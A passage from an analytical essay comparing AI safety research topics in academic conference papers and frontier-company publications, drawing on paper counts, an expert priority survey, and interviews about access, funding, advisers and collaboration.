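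Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recorded the authors' affiliations but ranked the risks across all the papers together. They also left out online forums and most preprints, where companies and non-profits often publish first. The ranking therefore reflects academic work more than company work, though it includes both. It also predates most of the research on large language models.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They wanted to know whether safety research deals with racial harm, and found that it almost never does. To do this, they sorted 2,182 safety papers by topic, which allows a rough comparison with Delaney and colleagues' 80 company papers.

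| Agenda | Company papers, 2022 to July 2024 | Conference papers, 2020 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, including alignment training and scalable oversight | 39% | 23% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 35% |
| Robustness, including red-teaming | 13% | 25% |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 11% | 0.5% |
| Safety by design (companies) or agent foundations (conferences) | 3% | 1.7% |
| Model organisms | 1% | 0.1% |
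| Multi-agent safety | 0% | 0.9% |
| Control | 0% | 0.1% |

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses before someone else does. The categories match only approximately; for example, the company figure for evaluations also includes tests of whether a model is inclined to cause harm.

Silva and Oduro break down their results by year, topic and conference but not by the authors' employers, so the right-hand column mixes academics with company researchers. The 80 papers from the three frontier developers would make up less than 4% of that column even if all of them had appeared at these conferences. Other companies and later papers may add much more, in which case the real difference between academics and frontier developers is probably larger than the table shows.

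#### How the topics changed

Interpretability and related work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, and agent foundations fell from 18% to 0.6%. The total number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 over the same period, so these percentages imply that interpretability still grew from 19 papers to about 417, and agent foundations from 6 to about 8.

Interpretability kept attracting researchers, but other topics attracted them faster. Work on attacking, constraining and evaluating models rose from 18% to 60% as companies released chatbots that anyone could attack. Agent foundations barely grew, while the field as a whole became almost 40 times as large. According to Delaney and colleagues, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long one of the main supporters of agent foundations, moved away from it because the institute doubted that the work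 would produce results before powerful AI arrived. GPUs and employers played no part in that decision.

#### How the definition changes the count

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* used a broader definition of safety that included robustness and explanations of a model's decisions. It found 2,874 papers purely about safety and 2,959 purely about ethics. Silva and Oduro compared its classifications with their own for papers that appear in both collections. *Mind the Gap!* had put 1,882 of these papers under safety. In their first screening, Silva and Oduro put only 27% of those there and most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning.

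Many professors come from robustness research, so whether that field counts as safety work affects any comparison of academia and industry. These professors may appear to have been safety researchers for a decade if it counts, or to have moved only in 2023, when they first attacked a language model instead of an image classifier, if it doesn't.

### What experts think researchers should do

Between December 2024 and March 2025, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate 105 topics in AI reliability and security. Respondents scored each topic from 1 to 5 for importance (whether solving it would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress). A topic's score for how promising it was equaled its average importance multiplied by its average tractability.

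Experts gave the highest rating to forecasting which new abilities models will gain as they grow, followed by testing whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Tests for deception and scheming came third, and monitoring AI agents came fourth. Experts also rated multi-agent safety highly, though it accounts for almost none of the papers in either count. Control came 15th. Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers on it, but O'Brien and colleagues note that Google DeepMind had endorsed the approach by 2025.

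These scores are rough. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and they rated about five topics each on average, so the top topic's score depends on three or four people. Experts were also encouraged to rate the topics they knew, and may have favoured their own. The low scores for machine learning theory are partly due to the $10 million budget and two-year limit in the questions, which suit developing a new test better than slow mathematical work.

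About half of those who described themselves were academics, but the published ranking combines the sectors. Even so, academics and company researchers may not differ much in their views of evaluation. The five topics whose ratings varied least were all about evaluating, monitoring or detecting something, and strong disagreement between the sectors should have made those ratings vary a lot. One of these topics, better methods for evaluating models, had 14 or 15 raters, so they probably included people from both sectors.

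Agreement about priorities has not led to many conference papers. Silva and Oduro found that only 11 of 2,182 conference papers on safety evaluated dangerous capabilities. They did not count company reports or the websites of non-profits such as METR, where some evaluations appear instead. But if academics agree that this work is among the most useful, something other than their opinion of it must be keeping them from doing it.

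### Why the agendas differ

Poor access to models may explain why academic and industry researchers work on different problems. Interpretability and red-teaming, which academics can do on open-weight models or by querying closed ones, together make up 54% of conference safety papers. Academics have much more difficulty testing a frontier model before its release or in a version without refusals. One of O'Brien and colleagues' respondents suggested helping academic laboratories and independent researchers work with the newest models.

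Limited access cannot fully explain which agendas academics neglect, because some of those agendas need very little access. Agent foundations requires only time and mathematics. Control experiments can use models that anyone can query, and Redwood Research, a non-profit, developed the approach. Model organisms are small by design. A more likely obstacle is that such work is harder to publish or less familiar to reviewers. About 94% of conference safety papers relied on automated measurements such as benchmark scores, which cannot be used to evaluate a theorem about an ideal agent.

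Access is an even weaker explanation for the figures on bias. Companies have the records of users' conversations with their chatbots, so they are better placed than academics to find out whether a model treats some users worse. Yet academics do the published research on bias. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have economic and reputational reasons to play down such problems. Companies may study bias privately without publishing, but that would also be the employer's decision.

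#### Managers, advisers and funders

Managers' decisions seem to explain the differences in what company researchers study better than access to resources does. All three frontier developers have their own models and plenty of computing power, but Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers in Delaney and colleagues' review. According to Transformer, Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to explain a model's internal computations.

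What academics work on also depends on other people's choices. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about why so few of them do research on human subjects. One doctoral student described an adviser who only wanted to improve benchmark scores and build human-level AI. The student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another student's mentors opposed working with human subjects at all.

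Money also affects what researchers work on. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another lost a grant and had to drop a neuroscience study that would have cost $300,000. Funders can make a research agenda popular, too. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and to grantmakers with similar views. If he is right, many academics, like Anthropic's staff, work on the subject partly because the people funding their work believe in it.

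#### Motives and training

These counts don't include what researchers hoped to achieve, so they can't show directly whether motives affect the choice of agenda. People who changed employer provide a partial test. Duvenaud changed topic each time he moved, whereas Carlini continued his security research. Employers seem able to redirect some researchers, while others choose an employer that will let them continue their existing work.

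A researcher's training may affect what they work on more than their motive or sector does. Bo and colleagues surveyed researchers with a technical background and researchers who study AI's effects on society about the same four risks. The two groups largely agreed on how serious the risks were, but the technical group rated studies of people as less useful, relative to benchmarks and other methods without human subjects, than the other group did. A computer scientist and a social scientist who are equally worried about AI could therefore choose different projects, even at the same university.

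On balance, employers' choices best explain why companies publish so much on human feedback and so little on bias. Limited access probably explains why academics run few tests of dangerous capabilities, though the pressure to publish may contribute. A difference in motives is the least supported of the three explanations, mainly because nobody has collected the right data. A better study would compare the topics of researchers' papers before and after they moved between universities and companies.

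### Papers written together

Joint projects could give academics access to company models and give company staff more freedom over topics. However, *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that mixed teams typically produced only 23% to 37% as many AI preprints as they would have if authors from the two sectors had teamed up at random.

Random mixing is a demanding standard because people usually write papers with colleagues at their own institution, so even two neighbouring universities might fall well short of it. The figures cover AI research in general, and alignment researchers could collaborate more than most because many already know one another. Still, the ratio stayed low even as teams grew.

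Company partners also tend to set conditions. Strauss and colleagues note that academic partnerships often tightly limit access and require the company's approval before publication. These terms suit a researcher who needs an unreleased model for a harmless-looking experiment better than one who expects to embarrass its developer.

Universities can offer companies formal ethics review in return. Three industry and non-profit researchers interviewed by Bo and colleagues said that lacking it made it difficult to study human subjects, especially in risky experiments. One non-profit addresses this by funding student fellowships at universities. Only about 1% of the conference safety papers involved studies of people, so there is plenty of room for more.

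Joint papers also make the counts less precise. Delaney and colleagues included a paper only if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked there, so they could miss a paper led by a doctoral student with several company co-authors. Strauss and colleagues divided each paper among its authors' institutions but gave every author only one affiliation, so a professor on leave at a company would count for only one sector.

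### Has safety research grown apart from universities?

Transformer argues that researchers worried about advanced AI have built a separate system, with its own training programmes, donors and places to publish. Many post their results on LessWrong or the more selective AI Alignment Forum instead of submitting them to conferences. In a 2023 post, Krueger listed three reasons people outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper, and they were too busy.

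The drawback, on this argument, is that mistakes go unnoticed. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore earlier work and then rediscover its methods. Critics of research into scheming compare it with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language, in which researchers read too much into the animals' behaviour. People who are afraid of AI may do the same with a suspicious answer from a model, and reviewers from the same small circle may share their fear.

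Defenders of the separate system reply that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the publication that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Reviewers in computer science are unpaid and overworked, and some use ChatGPT to do their reviews. Academics in machine learning also post preprints first. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says most people have already seen the important papers on Twitter by the time of a conference.

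The conference counts partly support each side. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and 97% of the safety papers from the whole period appeared at mainstream machine learning and language conferences. Safety research as a whole has clearly not left academic publishing. But control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risks together account for only 28 of the 2,182 papers. These topics are close to what people who fear a catastrophe worry about most, and the argument about insularity is much stronger for them than for interpretability or red-teaming.

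Distrust between the sectors may help keep them apart. One academic told Bo and colleagues that people in AI safety are probably prejudiced against traditional academia because they think much of the good research was done elsewhere. A manager at a non-profit worried that people trust company research too readily because they assume companies have the best scientists.

Hobbhahn's point about speed is convincing for tests of a particular model, since the model may be obsolete before anyone reviews the paper. It is much less convincing for research on general questions, such as whether models trained in a certain way tend to deceive people, because the answers will still matter after three months. Authors can also post a preprint as soon as they finish and then send the paper for review, as most academics in the field already do.
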